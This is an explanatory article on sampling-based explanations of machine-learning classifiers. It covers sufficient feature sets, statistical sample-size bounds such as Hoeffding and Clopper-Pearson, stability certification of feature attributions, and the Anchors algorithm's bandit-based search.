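# Sampling-based explanations with statistical confidence guarantees

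## What is a sufficient feature set, and why estimate one by sampling?

A sampling-based explanation uses random trials on a machine-learning model to explain why it gave a particular output. It picks out a few parts of the input and estimates how often the output would stay the same if those parts were fixed and the rest were redrawn at random. Because the estimate comes from a finite number of trials, it carries a stated confidence, as an opinion poll does. Such explanations belong to explainable AI, which aims to make the decisions of opaque models understandable to people. Informal methods in that field highlight the inputs that seem important but offer no guarantees. Logical methods prove that certain inputs determine the output, but finding a proof for a large neural network usually takes too much computation. Sampling is meant to keep some of the rigour with a manageable amount of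 computation.

Most of the models being explained are classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, consisting of features x₁, …, x_d, and returns one of a fixed list of classes. A typical example is a bank's model that takes facts about a loan applicant as features and returns "approve" or "deny". Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) imagine an applicant who gets the loan despite a credit history shorter than ten years. A strict explanation of the approval might need six conditions, covering account age, citizenship, income, debt-to-income ratio, credit history and employment. The model approves every applicant who meets all six, regardless of their other features. An explanation that tolerates rare exceptions might need only two of these conditions, those on income and debt, but the model denies 2% of the applicants who meet both.

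### Definitions

Let S be a set of features and x_S the values that the input x has on them. S is a sufficient feature set for x if every input z that agrees with x on S gets the same output:

$$\forall z:\quad z_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(x)$$

The features outside S are the free features. Under the definition, they can take any values, including combinations that no real applicant has. Logicians also call a sufficient set a "sufficient reason" or a "weak abductive explanation", where "weak" means that S may contain unnecessary features. The set of all features is always sufficient, so small sets are more interesting.

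The relaxed version puts a probability in place of "every". Keep the features in S, draw the free features from some perturbation distribution D, and see how likely the output is to stay as it was. That probability is the precision of S, and the relaxed definition requires it to reach a threshold τ:

$$\mathrm{prec}(S) \;=\; \Pr_{z \sim D}\big[\, f(z) = f(x) \;\big|\; z_S = x_S \,\big] \;\ge\; \tau$$

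The failure probability, p = 1 − prec(S), is the chance that the output changes when S stays fixed. For the two loan conditions, the precision is 0.98, so p is 0.02. If there are finitely many inputs and D gives each a positive probability, setting τ = 1 gives the exact definition. Precision always depends on D, which is difficult to choose, and much of the theory assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

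The coverage of an explanation is the probability that a random input satisfies its conditions, Pr[z_S = x_S]. If the six loan conditions were independent yes-or-no facts, each with even odds, the six-condition explanation would apply to one applicant in 64 and the two-condition explanation to one in four.

The threshold τ, the tolerance ε and the confidence 1 − δ are easy to confuse. The threshold is the precision required of the explanation, and it would mean the same thing if precision could be computed exactly. The tolerance is the error allowed in an estimated probability or, when no draw produced a failure, the largest failure probability that the draws do not rule out. The confidence is the probability, over the random samples, that the procedure's statement is true. Suppose τ = 0.95, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, and a procedure accepts a set whenever the set's estimated precision reaches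 τ. An accepted set then has a true precision of at least 0.93, with 99% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.9% would make this statement more trustworthy but would not raise the 0.93 bound, so up to 7% of the redrawn inputs could still get a different output.

Differences in notation between papers make this worse. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses δ for the threshold called τ here, while *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) writes it as 1 − ε.

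### A tree small enough to count

If a model is small enough, we can count inputs instead of sampling them. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a decision tree, which classifies an input through a chain of questions about single features. Features 1 and 3 can each take four values and feature 2 can take five, so there are 80 possible inputs. The input to explain is (2, 3, 1), and its output is "minus".

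The tree branches on feature 1 first. For three of that feature's four values, including 2, the output is minus when feature 2 has one of four particular values (including 3) and feature 3 has one of three particular values (including 1). For the remaining value of feature 1, the output does not depend on feature 3 and is minus for two of feature 2's five values, neither of which is 3.

Only the full set {1, 2, 3} is exactly sufficient, since freeing any one feature allows the output to flip. If all inputs are equally likely, the precision of smaller sets can be found by counting. With features 1 and 2 fixed, three of the four values of feature 3 keep the output, so the precision is 3/4. With only feature 1 fixed, the other two features have 5 × 4 = 20 combinations, of which 4 × 3 = 12 keep the output, so the precision is 0.6. With only feature 3 fixed, there are again 20 combinations. For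 each of three values of feature 1, four values of feature 2 keep the output, which gives 12 combinations. The remaining value of feature 1 adds two more, so the precision is 14/20, or 0.7.

| Fixed set S | Inputs that agree with x on S | Of these, output minus | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| {1, 3} | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| {2, 3} | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| {1} | 20 | 12 | 0.6 |
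| {2} | 16 | 9 | 0.5625 |
| {3} | 20 | 14 | 0.7 |

At τ = 0.7, feature 3 alone can replace a set of three features, though with a failure probability of 0.3. The set {1, 2} also meets the threshold and is locally minimal, because removing either feature drops the precision below the threshold, but it is twice as large as {3}. A procedure that starts from all the features and discards what it can will end at one of these two sets, depending on which feature it tries first.

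Under the relaxed definition, fixing another feature can also lower the precision. The same tree shows this for an input that has the remaining value of feature 1 and one of the two values of feature 2 that then produce minus. With nothing fixed, 44 of the 80 inputs share its output, a precision of 0.55, but with feature 1 fixed, only 8 of 20 do, a precision of 0.4. Under the exact definition, adding a feature to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, so checking that no single feature can be removed is enough to show that none of its smaller subsets is sufficient. That check is not enough under the relaxed definition, and Bassan and colleagues trace much of the difficulty of the subject to this point.

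### Why people accept exceptions

The relaxed definition is used partly because proofs take a lot of computation, and partly because exact explanations are often too long to be useful. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of adversarial patches, small regions of an image that an attacker can alter to change a classifier's output. An exact explanation has to fix enough pixels to block every such patch, so it spreads over much of the picture even when the object that led to the classification is small. Koriche and colleagues draw on psychology, noting that people hold about seven separate items in short-term memory and can reason about only four or five interacting variables.

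Izza and colleagues measured how much shorter explanations become when exceptions are allowed. On random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, they used sampling with τ = 0.95 across 17 datasets. For *ionosphere*, which has 34 features, exact explanations had 21.5 features on average and the relaxed ones 2.9, with an average precision of 0.96. For *german* the average length fell from 12.3 to 3.2. In a few cases the explanations barely shrank. For *parity5+5* the average length went from 6.8 to 6.4, as one would expect if the class depends on whether a count is odd or even, since every relevant feature would then always matter. For a simplified kind of neural network that distinguished handwritten zeros from eights, explanations shrank from 28.8 pixels to 10.1 at τ = 0.99. That experiment used an approximate counting program instead of sampling, and 11 of 100 runs hit the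 time limit.

The explanation is shorter because it leaves out conditions that matter only in uncommon combinations. This suits a reader who wants the gist of a decision, but it is much less useful to someone worried about those combinations.

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed explaining a model's output with if-then rules, which they named anchors. An earlier method, LIME, explains a single output by fitting a simple linear model around the input. Its weights may be accurate nearby, but the user cannot tell how far "nearby" extends, whereas it is clear which inputs a rule applies to. One of their examples concerns a model that answers questions about images. For one picture, the anchor was the single word "What", and the model answered "banana" about 95% of the time when the question contained that word. This behavior is a defect, and an explanation that allowed no exceptions could not have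 reduced it to one word. Precision cannot be computed exactly for arbitrary models, so they estimated it from samples and accepted high precision with high probability.

Logic-based explanation developed separately. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) traces it to two research teams that independently sought a rigorous alternative to the informal methods. The logic-based and informal lines of work met in 2019, when *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) relaxed the logicians' definition to allow a small probability of failure and examined how hard such sets are to find. In the 2021 version, Wäldchen and colleagues remark that practical tools, including anchors, already relied on the relaxed definition, and they conjecture that their hardness results also hold for anchors for many choices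 of D.

### What an exact answer costs

Checking whether a given set is exactly sufficient for a neural network is a verification problem, which means either finding an input in a certain region that changes the output or proving that none exists. A proof has to rule out every combination of free values, and there are exponentially many. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) cut the average time for an exact explanation of a convolutional network that reads traffic signs from 185 seconds to 138. It also reports the first formal explanations (not proven minimal) for a residual network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Its guarantees hold only while each free pixel stays within a small radius of its original value, whereas the definition lets free pixels take any value.

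Computing a precision exactly is no easier, because it means counting inputs. The tree above has only 80, but a black-and-white image of 784 pixels with ten fixed can be completed in 2⁷⁷⁴ ways. Marques-Silva describes a shortcut for decision trees. Each path through the tree covers a block of inputs whose size is a simple product, so the count can be found by adding up the block sizes. Nobody knows of a comparable shortcut for neural networks in general.

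Finding a good set requires a search as well as the counting. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that it is NP^PP-complete to decide whether some set of at most k features reaches the threshold τ, for any fixed τ strictly between 0 and 1. Their proof is for Boolean circuits, and it carries over to neural networks because these can imitate circuits. NP is the class of problems in which a proposed solution is easy to check, though there may be exponentially many proposals to try. PP is the class of problems that involve deciding whether more than half of exponentially many cases come out "yes". An NP^PP problem combines the two, so there are exponentially many candidate sets and checking each one requires a huge count. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class. Researchers assume the class to be much harder than either NP or PP, as *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining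 Neural Network Decisions* (2019) notes.

This is a worst-case result, which can be misleading. Marques-Silva stresses that automated reasoners routinely solve enormous instances of problems that look intractable in theory, but he expects this one to be beyond them for general classifiers. The decision problem is easier when counting is easy, dropping from NP^PP to NP for decision trees, according to *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021). But Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that, even for a decision tree, finding a relaxed explanation with no smaller qualifying subset is NP-hard, whereas finding its exact counterpart takes polynomial time.

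Sampling replaces the exact count with an estimate. One fixes S, draws values for the free features, runs the model and tallies how often the output changes. This requires only black-box access, the ability to query the model for outputs, and the number of draws depends on ε and δ, not on how many features are free. Such a simple procedure can get around a PP-hard problem because, as Wäldchen and colleagues explain, the hardness comes from borderline cases, where the true precision is so close to τ that no reasonable number of draws can determine which side it is on. Someone who wants a precision of 0.95 seldom minds getting 0.9499999. If one assumes a gap, so that every set has a precision of either at least τ or at most τ − γ for some fixed γ > 0, a randomised algorithm can solve the counting part quickly with a small chance of error.

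Finding a small set does not get easier in the same way. Wäldchen and colleagues show that even with the gap, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest possible size, for any α > 0, unless P = NP. Returning all d features already guarantees a factor of d, so for large inputs the theorem rules out any substantially better guarantee.

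## How many samples does one certificate need, and what does it state?

The simplest certificate concerns one set S, chosen before sampling starts. N independent samples of the free features are then drawn. If k of the N outputs differ from f(x), the estimated failure probability is p̂ = k/N and the estimated precision is 1 − p̂. How large must N be for p̂ to reliably estimate the true p?

### Two ways to choose N

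Each draw is like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "failure" with probability p. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed frequency is likely to stray from p. Write X for the result of one draw, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr[\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon] \;\le\; e^{-sN\varepsilon}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[e^{s(X-p)}]\big)^N$$

Hoeffding proved that the expectation on the right is at most e^(s²/8) for any random quantity that stays within an interval of length 1. The whole right-hand side is then at most e^(N(s²/8 − sε)), which is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2Nε²). An error in the other direction obeys the same limit, so the chance of an error of ε or more either way is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for N gives

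$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At ε = δ = 0.05, 738 draws are enough.

A much smaller number will do if every draw leaves the output unchanged. Suppose the true failure probability were above ε. Each draw would then come out clean with probability below 1 − ε, and all N of them with probability below (1 − ε)^N. Choosing N so that this is at most δ gives

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

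At δ = 0.05, a certificate needs 59 clean draws for ε = 0.05 and 299 for ε = 0.01. As a rule of thumb, N clean draws rule out failure probabilities above 3/N with 95% confidence. *CC-Cert* (2021), which tests neural networks on randomly transformed images, gives its bound in the same form, a constant divided by the number of trials.

| Tolerance ε | δ | Draws by Hoeffding | Draws if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
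| 0.1 | 0.1 | 150 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 | 59 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 1,521 | 135 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,445 | 299 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 38,005 | 688 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles the number of draws, but cutting the tolerance ε to a fifth multiplies Hoeffding's number by 25 and the zero-failure number by about five. When the failures of interest are very rare, ε must be very small, so even the zero-failure number is large.

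The zero-failure test also rejects many good sets. A set with p = 0.01 is well within a tolerance of 0.05, yet it has a 45% chance of producing at least one failure in 59 draws. Planning for 93 draws and allowing one failure gives the same guarantee and lowers that set's chance of rejection to 24%. The allowance has to be chosen before sampling, because stopping at 59 draws if there are no failures but continuing to 93 after one failure raises the maximum chance of wrongly certifying a set from 5% to 7.5%.

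*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveyed programs that estimate the behavior of random systems by simulation. Many of these recompute a confidence interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This breaks the guarantee, even if the interval would be valid for a fixed number of runs, because the interval's width is correlated with the estimate. Of the ten programs that let the user set a tolerance for a probability, only two had a sound default method.

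Each draw yields one yes-or-no answer, and the chance of any given tally from N answers depends only on p, so neither formula includes the number of free features. Pollsters use equally large samples for small and large countries for the same reason. Each draw does take longer with a bigger model, however, and a given failure probability means more failing inputs as the number of free features grows. In the black-and-white image of 784 pixels with ten fixed, a failure probability of 1% under uniform draws would mean more than 2⁷⁶⁷ images with a different output.

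### Exact binomial intervals

Hoeffding's inequality is loosest at precisions near 1, where explanations need it most. The term s²/8 in the derivation allows for the largest variance that a yes-or-no draw can have. The actual variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. With 738 draws, the standard deviation of p̂ falls from 1.8 percentage points at p = 0.5 to 0.4 at p = 0.01 or 0.99, but Hoeffding's margin stays at five points. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, point out that the inequality holds for any bounded quantity, so methods built for yes-or-no outcomes unsurprisingly do better.

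The best known of these is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures in N draws would have probability δ/2. Its lower limit is the value at which k or more failures would have probability δ/2. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the interval as all the values of p that a two-sided binomial test would not reject. If only the upper limit matters, it can be calculated with δ in place of δ/2. For k = 0, the condition is then (1 − p)^N = δ, which gives the zero-failure bound.

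The Clopper-Pearson interval can be much narrower than Hoeffding's. After 738 draws without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability is 5% with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.5% with the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. After two failures in 100 draws, Hoeffding's 95% interval runs from 0 to 15.6% and the Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.2% to 7.0%. Budde and colleagues found that even in the worst case for Clopper-Pearson, when half of the draws fail, it needs 9,701 draws for a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, compared with 18,445 for Hoeffding. Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson interval "exact", but Meggendorfer and colleagues warn that the name is slightly misleading, because for many failure probabilities the interval contains the true value more often than the confidence level requires.

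The interval in most textbooks is less safe. It takes p̂ plus or minus a multiple of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), assuming that p̂ roughly follows a bell curve. If no draw fails, the interval has zero width, so even ten draws without a failure would wrongly imply that failures are impossible. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) cautions that for rare events the interval's real confidence can fall well below the nominal level even in very large samples. Budde and colleagues give an example in which a rare event accounts for the average being estimated. With 500 simulation runs, nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true average only about 39% of the time. If the event has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring per run, 39% is the chance of seeing it at least once in 500 runs.

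The Wilson interval with continuity correction, a refinement of the bell-curve approach, has too little coverage at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1. Meggendorfer and colleagues first counted it among the reliable methods, but the same three researchers, writing later with Budde and Hartmanns, classed it as unsound for this reason. Explanations with high precision fall in that range of p, so Clopper-Pearson is the better default for them.

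An interval also allows a stricter test than comparing the estimate with the threshold τ. This test certifies S if the whole interval for the precision is at or above τ, rejects S if the whole interval is below τ, and is otherwise inconclusive. A certified set then has precision of at least τ, rather than τ − ε, at the stated confidence.

### What the confidence refers to

If we ran the whole procedure many times on the same S, with N new draws each time, then at 95% confidence at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain p in the long run. Once a particular run is over, its interval is fixed and either contains p or does not. The 95% therefore describes the procedure and is not the probability that this certificate is true.

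The share of certificates that are false can be much larger than the procedure's error rate. Suppose a bank has 1,000 explanations, all fixed in advance, of which 900 have a failure probability p of 0.06 and 100 have a p of 0. The bank makes 59 draws for each explanation and certifies "p is at most 0.05" if none of them fails. A bad explanation, with p = 0.06, passes with probability 0.94⁵⁹, or 2.6%, so about 23 of the 900 pass, as do all 100 good ones. About 19% of the certificates are then false, although the procedure wrongly certifies fewer than 5% of the bad explanations, as guaranteed. If only ten of the 1,000 explanations had been good, about 72% of the certificates would have been false.

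Specialists also state this imprecisely. Meggendorfer and colleagues define their task as finding an interval that contains p with probability 1 − δ *given* the observed frequency. Taken literally, that is a different and stronger property than their recommended methods guarantee.

A Bayesian analysis does deliver a probability for the certificate at hand. It requires a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each value of p was before the draws. If all values from 0 to 1 were equally plausible, then after N clean draws

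$$\Pr[\,p \le \varepsilon \mid \text{no failures}\,] \;=\; 1-(1-\varepsilon)^{N+1}$$

For ε = 0.05 and N = 59 this comes to 95.4%, almost the same figure as before, but it now applies to this particular explanation. The agreement depends on the uniform prior. In the bank example, the right prior is the mix of 900 bad and 100 good explanations, which gives 81%.

A Bayesian can also ask whether S is exactly sufficient, meaning p = 0, but the answer depends mostly on the prior. A uniform prior assigns zero probability to p = 0, and no number of clean draws can raise it. If the prior instead puts 10% on p = 0 and spreads the rest evenly, the probability of exact sufficiency after 59 clean draws is 87%, and if it puts 1% there, the probability is 38%. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid Bayesian intervals because they could not justify a prior for the systems they study. For explanations, a prior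 could come from a record of how earlier explanations of the same model turned out, provided the new ones arise in the same way.

### The Stability Certification Algorithm

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) use both sample-size bounds in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. A feature attribution scores each input feature by its importance, and people often keep the highest-scoring features as the explanation. Jin and colleagues hide all the other features by setting them to zero and check what the model predicts from the explanation alone. Then they reveal some of the hidden features. This can change the prediction, which one would not expect if the explanation were good. In one of their examples, a model classifies a photograph as a loggerhead sea turtle from the explanation alone, but switches to "coral reef" when three more pieces of the photograph appear.

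An explanation is *hard stable* at radius r if revealing any r or fewer hidden features leaves the prediction unchanged. Soft stability instead measures the stability rate τ_r, which is the probability that the prediction stays unchanged when we reveal a set of at most r hidden features, chosen uniformly at random from all such sets. This rate plays the role of a precision, not a required threshold as the letter τ might suggest. The perturbation distribution is narrower than in the definition of a sufficient feature set, because each hidden feature can take only its original value or zero, and at most r of them can take their original value.

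The Stability Certification Algorithm draws N of these partial reveals and reports the share that preserve the prediction. The paper's first theorem applies Hoeffding's bound to that share. With ε = δ = 0.1, as Jin and colleagues set them, this gives N = 150. The second theorem is the zero-failure bound, which would need only 22 draws at the same settings, but Jin and colleagues still used 150.

The vision experiments used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each cut into 196 square patches as features, so an explanation made of the top quarter had 49 patches. The models were a Vision Transformer and two convolutional networks. For language, the researchers ran RoBERTa on 10,653 items from TweetEval, a set of tweet classification tasks, with each token (a word or part of one) as a feature. They compared explanations from LIME, from SHAP (which scores features with a formula from game theory), from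 two gradient-based methods and from random selection.

On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and every method beat random selection. On tweets, the methods were hard to tell apart. Similar-looking explanations of the same image can have very different stability rates. In a post on DebugML, the team's blog, LIME's explanation of one picture has a stability rate of 0.37 at radius 2, while SHAP's, which overlaps heavily with it, has a rate of 0.76. This difference is well beyond a margin of 0.1.

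Hoeffding's inequality gives an unnecessarily wide interval for explanations with high stability. Another example in the post has an estimated rate of 0.953, which would fit 143 successes in 150 draws. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range from 0.853 to 1, while the Clopper-Pearson interval for the same draws runs from 0.914 to 0.978.

Jin and colleagues report that their sampling method certifies more than MuS, the only earlier method for certifying stability. MuS replaces the model with a smoothed version that averages predictions over many copies of the input, each of which keeps each feature with probability λ. It proves hard stability for the smoothed model, up to a radius that can never exceed 1/(2λ), or four features at λ = 1/8. Lowering λ allows larger radii but makes the model less accurate. The sampling method works on the original model and gives informative results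 even at a radius of 100 patches.

However, the comparison favors sampling because the two methods were measured differently. For MuS, the researchers plotted the share of inputs with a proof that no reveal within the radius changes the prediction, while for soft stability they plotted how often random reveals preserve it. If 90% of reveals preserve the prediction, the explanation counts as 0.9 on the soft scale and 0 on the MuS scale. Despite this stricter standard, MuS was sometimes competitive on tweets at small radii.

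Used alongside sampling, mild smoothing (λ of at least 0.5) generally raised stability rates while slightly reducing accuracy. Jin and colleagues also prove that smoothing shrinks the gap between a lower bound on the stability rate and 1 by a factor of λ, but this does not guarantee that the stability rate itself rises.

### Does the second theorem certify hard stability?

According to the second theorem, titled "Certifying Hard Stability", if all N sampled reveals preserve the prediction, then with confidence 1 − δ a random reveal changes it with probability at most ε. This limits the share of violations, but hard stability requires that there be none (τ_r = 1), as the paper notes. The proof conflates these conditions when it describes an explanation that is not hard stable as one with τ_r < 1 − ε. An explanation with a stability rate of 0.95 is also not hard stable, but the proof does not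 cover it at ε = 0.1.

The gap matters at the scale of these experiments. With 49 of 196 patches in the explanation, 147 are hidden, and there are 10,879 ways to reveal at most two of them. Suppose one hidden patch flips the prediction whenever it is revealed. It appears in 147 of the 10,879 combinations, or 1.4%. The 22 draws that the theorem requires would all miss it 74% of the time, and even 150 draws would miss it 13% of the time. The explanation would then be certified for "hard stability" although revealing that one patch always flips the prediction. If only one specific pair of patches flipped the prediction, 150 draws would miss it 98.6% of the time.

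Sampling can rule out even a single bad reveal only if ε is below 1/10,879, which takes about 25,000 draws at δ = 0.1. Checking every reveal takes 10,879 and leaves no doubt. So random draws with replacement are a poor way to check hard stability, even where such a check is feasible. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and do not protect against an adversary, and that this may be insufficient in some high-stakes settings. The second theorem needs fewer samples because it makes a one-sided claim and applies only after a perfect record, which is a better explanation than theirs, that the event to verify is simpler.

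### Approximate model counting

Sampling needs only black-box access. Someone who can write the model as a logical formula has another option, which is to estimate the *number* of inputs that satisfy the formula. The program ApproxMC does this by adding random constraints to the formula, each of which removes about half of the solutions. When few enough are left for a solver to list, it counts them and scales the result back up. Izza and colleagues used it to count the inputs that agree with x on S and get the same output. If the true count is η, the program's estimate η* satisfies

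$$\Pr\Big[\,\tfrac{\eta}{1+\varepsilon} \;\le\; \eta^* \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\,\eta\,\Big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta$$

Dividing this by the number of inputs that agree with x on S, which is easy to compute, gives an estimate of the precision under uniform draws.

The error here is relative to the quantity counted, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives a fixed margin. Izza and colleagues call the relative bound stronger and the resulting estimate more accurate. That is true for small probabilities, but the advantage nearly disappears at the high precision a useful explanation needs. With ε = 0.05 and a precision of 0.1, the relative bound allows an error of about 0.005 and the fixed margin allows 0.05. At a precision of 0.99, the relative bound allows estimates from 0.943 upward and the fixed margin allows estimates from 0.94 upward. The quantity that matters is the failure probability, and if its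 true value is 0.001, an error of 0.05 in the precision is fifty times as large.

The remedy is to have the program count the failing inputs instead, which are those that agree with x on S but get a different output. The estimate of a failure probability of 0.001 then lies between about 0.00095 and 0.00105. Plain sampling would need roughly 1.5 million draws to match this at 95% confidence. A relative guarantee on the failing count also distinguishes zero from any positive number, since an estimate within a constant factor of zero must be zero. It can therefore support a claim of exact sufficiency at confidence 1 − δ, which no number of draws without a failure can do unless a prior is assumed.

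Deciding whether any failing input exists is the verification problem that sampling was meant to avoid. How hard this is depends on the form of the formula. *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt, 2026) deals with formulas that list alternatives, at least one of which must hold. For these, randomised algorithms can estimate the count to within a relative error in polynomial time. For formulas that list requirements, all of which must hold, even estimating the count is NP-hard. Izza and colleagues' encodings of random forests and neural networks take this harder form.

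Izza and colleagues' digit experiments used binarized networks, whose weights and internal signals are only +1 or −1. Even so, the average time per explanation with the counting program ranged from 28 to 345 seconds across seven pairs of digits. With sampling, explanations of random forests took 0.13 to 6.6 seconds on average, but the times are not directly comparable because the models differ. In preliminary tests with thresholds up to 0.97, counting and sampling gave similar results. Izza and colleagues kept the counting program for the networks, which had a stricter threshold.

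## How do algorithms search for a small set with noisy estimates?

The sample sizes given so far apply to one set chosen before sampling starts. An explainer also has to find that set, and an input with d features has 2^d possible sets. Practical methods test some of these sets on random draws, keep those with good estimates, and stop when the estimates are good enough. If a method doesn't correct for using the estimates to choose sets and to decide when to stop, its stated confidence is too high.

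Suppose a search runs the 59-draw test from the bank example on 20 sets, each with a failure probability of 0.06. Each set has a 2.6% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 41%. The user then sees a set with no failures in 59 draws and is not told about the other 19 sets. This is the multiple testing problem. The standard remedy is the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of m tests makes an error is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities. Running each test at δ/m therefore keeps the chance of any error to at most δ, even if the tests are not independent.

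Using the data to decide when to stop sampling also breaks the guarantee, as it did for the simulation programs in the previous section. If someone repeats the 59-draw test with new draws after every failure, a set with p just above 0.05 will pass within ten attempts about 39% of the time. An algorithm that keeps sampling until a bound crosses the threshold therefore needs a bound that becomes more conservative each time it checks the data.

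### How Anchors builds a rule

Anchors were first proposed as if-then explanations, and *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) added a full search algorithm. An anchor is a list of conditions that the input x meets. For text, a condition is the presence of a word. In one example, a model rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor consists of the words "not" and "bad". For a numeric feature, a condition can be a range, such as an age from 29 to 37, which restricts the feature without fixing its value.

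The algorithm aims to find the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision reaches τ with probability at least 1 − δ. There are exponentially many rules, so it builds them one condition at a time, starting with the empty rule, which applies to every input. In the first round, the five-word sentence gives five candidates, one per word. If "not" is selected, the second round has four candidates, each combining "not" with one other word.

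The algorithm has to compare the candidate rules' precisions, which it can only estimate. Giving every candidate the same number of draws would waste most of them on clearly poor candidates, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and wants to find the best one in few pulls. Each candidate rule is an arm. Pulling the arm means drawing an input that satisfies the rule and running the model on it, and the reward is 1 if the output is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

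The bandit algorithm is KL-LUCB, from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. It keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on every candidate's precision. If a share r̂ of N draws kept the output, the bounds are the smallest and largest values of r for which

$$N\left[\hat r \ln\frac{\hat r}{r} + (1-\hat r)\ln\frac{1-\hat r}{1-r}\right] \;\le\; \beta$$

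The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a true precision of r would fit an observed share of r̂. Like the Clopper-Pearson interval, and unlike Hoeffding's, these bounds tighten when r̂ is close to 0 or 1. The number β sets the level of caution. In the source code of Alibi, an explanation library from the company Seldon, it is

$$\beta = \ln L + \ln\ln L, \qquad L = \frac{405.5\; n\; t^{1.1}}{\delta}$$

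where n is the number of candidates and t counts the steps taken so far in the round. Dividing δ by n allows for the many candidates, and the factor involving t allows for the repeated looks. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, a rule that kept the output in 95 of 100 draws at the first step has bounds of 0.75 and 0.999. The Clopper-Pearson interval for a single set chosen in advance would run from 0.89 to 0.98. If the rule has kept the output in 950 of 1,000 draws by the tenth step, its bounds are 0.90 and 0.98.

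At each step, KL-LUCB finds the candidate with the highest average so far (the leader) and the one with the highest upper bound among the rest (the rival). It samples only these two and updates their bounds. It stops when the rival's upper bound is no more than ε above the leader's lower bound. The leader's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's, with probability at least 1 − δ. Without the tolerance ε, the algorithm could keep sampling two equally good candidates forever. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan compared this kind of targeted sampling with "racing", which samples all remaining candidates equally and eliminates the weaker ones, and found strong evidence in favor of targeting.

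The number of candidates can still be a problem, since every word in a long text is a candidate. *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm* (2017) argues that the existing guarantees for KL-based methods worsen more than necessary as the number of arms grows. It proposes a variant, lil-KLUCB, for crowdsourcing, where the number of arms can be very large.

The best rule in a round may still not be precise enough, so the algorithm next compares the rule's precision with τ. While τ lies between the lower and upper bounds on that precision, the algorithm draws more samples. If the lower bound is above τ, the simplest version of the algorithm returns the rule. If the upper bound is below τ, that version adds another condition.

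### Beam search and coverage

This simple version is greedy. It keeps one rule per round and can never remove a condition, so it may end with an unnecessary feature. In the small decision tree from the first section, fixing feature 3 alone gives a precision of 0.7, and fixing feature 1 alone gives 0.6. With ε = 0.1, KL-LUCB may return either, because 0.6 is within 0.1 of the best. If τ is 0.65, the search can stop after picking feature 3, but after picking feature 1 it has to add a second feature and may end with {1, 3}, in which feature 1 is unnecessary.

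Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a *beam search*, which keeps the B best rules from each round and extends all of them. Whenever a rule passes the check against τ, the algorithm compares its coverage with that of the best anchor so far and keeps the one with higher coverage. Adding a condition can't increase coverage, so the search can discard any rule that covers less than the best anchor. In their experiments, they set B = 10, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95, and each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes. They left the effect of changing B, ε and δ to future work.

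The search can always fall back on the rule that fixes every feature, which has a precision of 1. Some anchors are nearly as long as that rule. In an example from census data, the model gives a man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor has nine conditions for an input with 12 features. Almost any change to the input would flip the prediction, so no short rule is precise enough.

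Coverage is also an estimate, which Alibi computes from 10,000 draws and reports without a confidence interval. A suitable collection of texts for estimating coverage may not be available. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) report in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that the default implementation for text instead minimises the length of the anchor, because shorter anchors tend to have greater coverage. If several anchors qualify, which often happens when the model is confident, the implementation picks one at random, so two runs on the same sentence can return different anchors that are both correct.

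### Does δ cover one round or the whole search?

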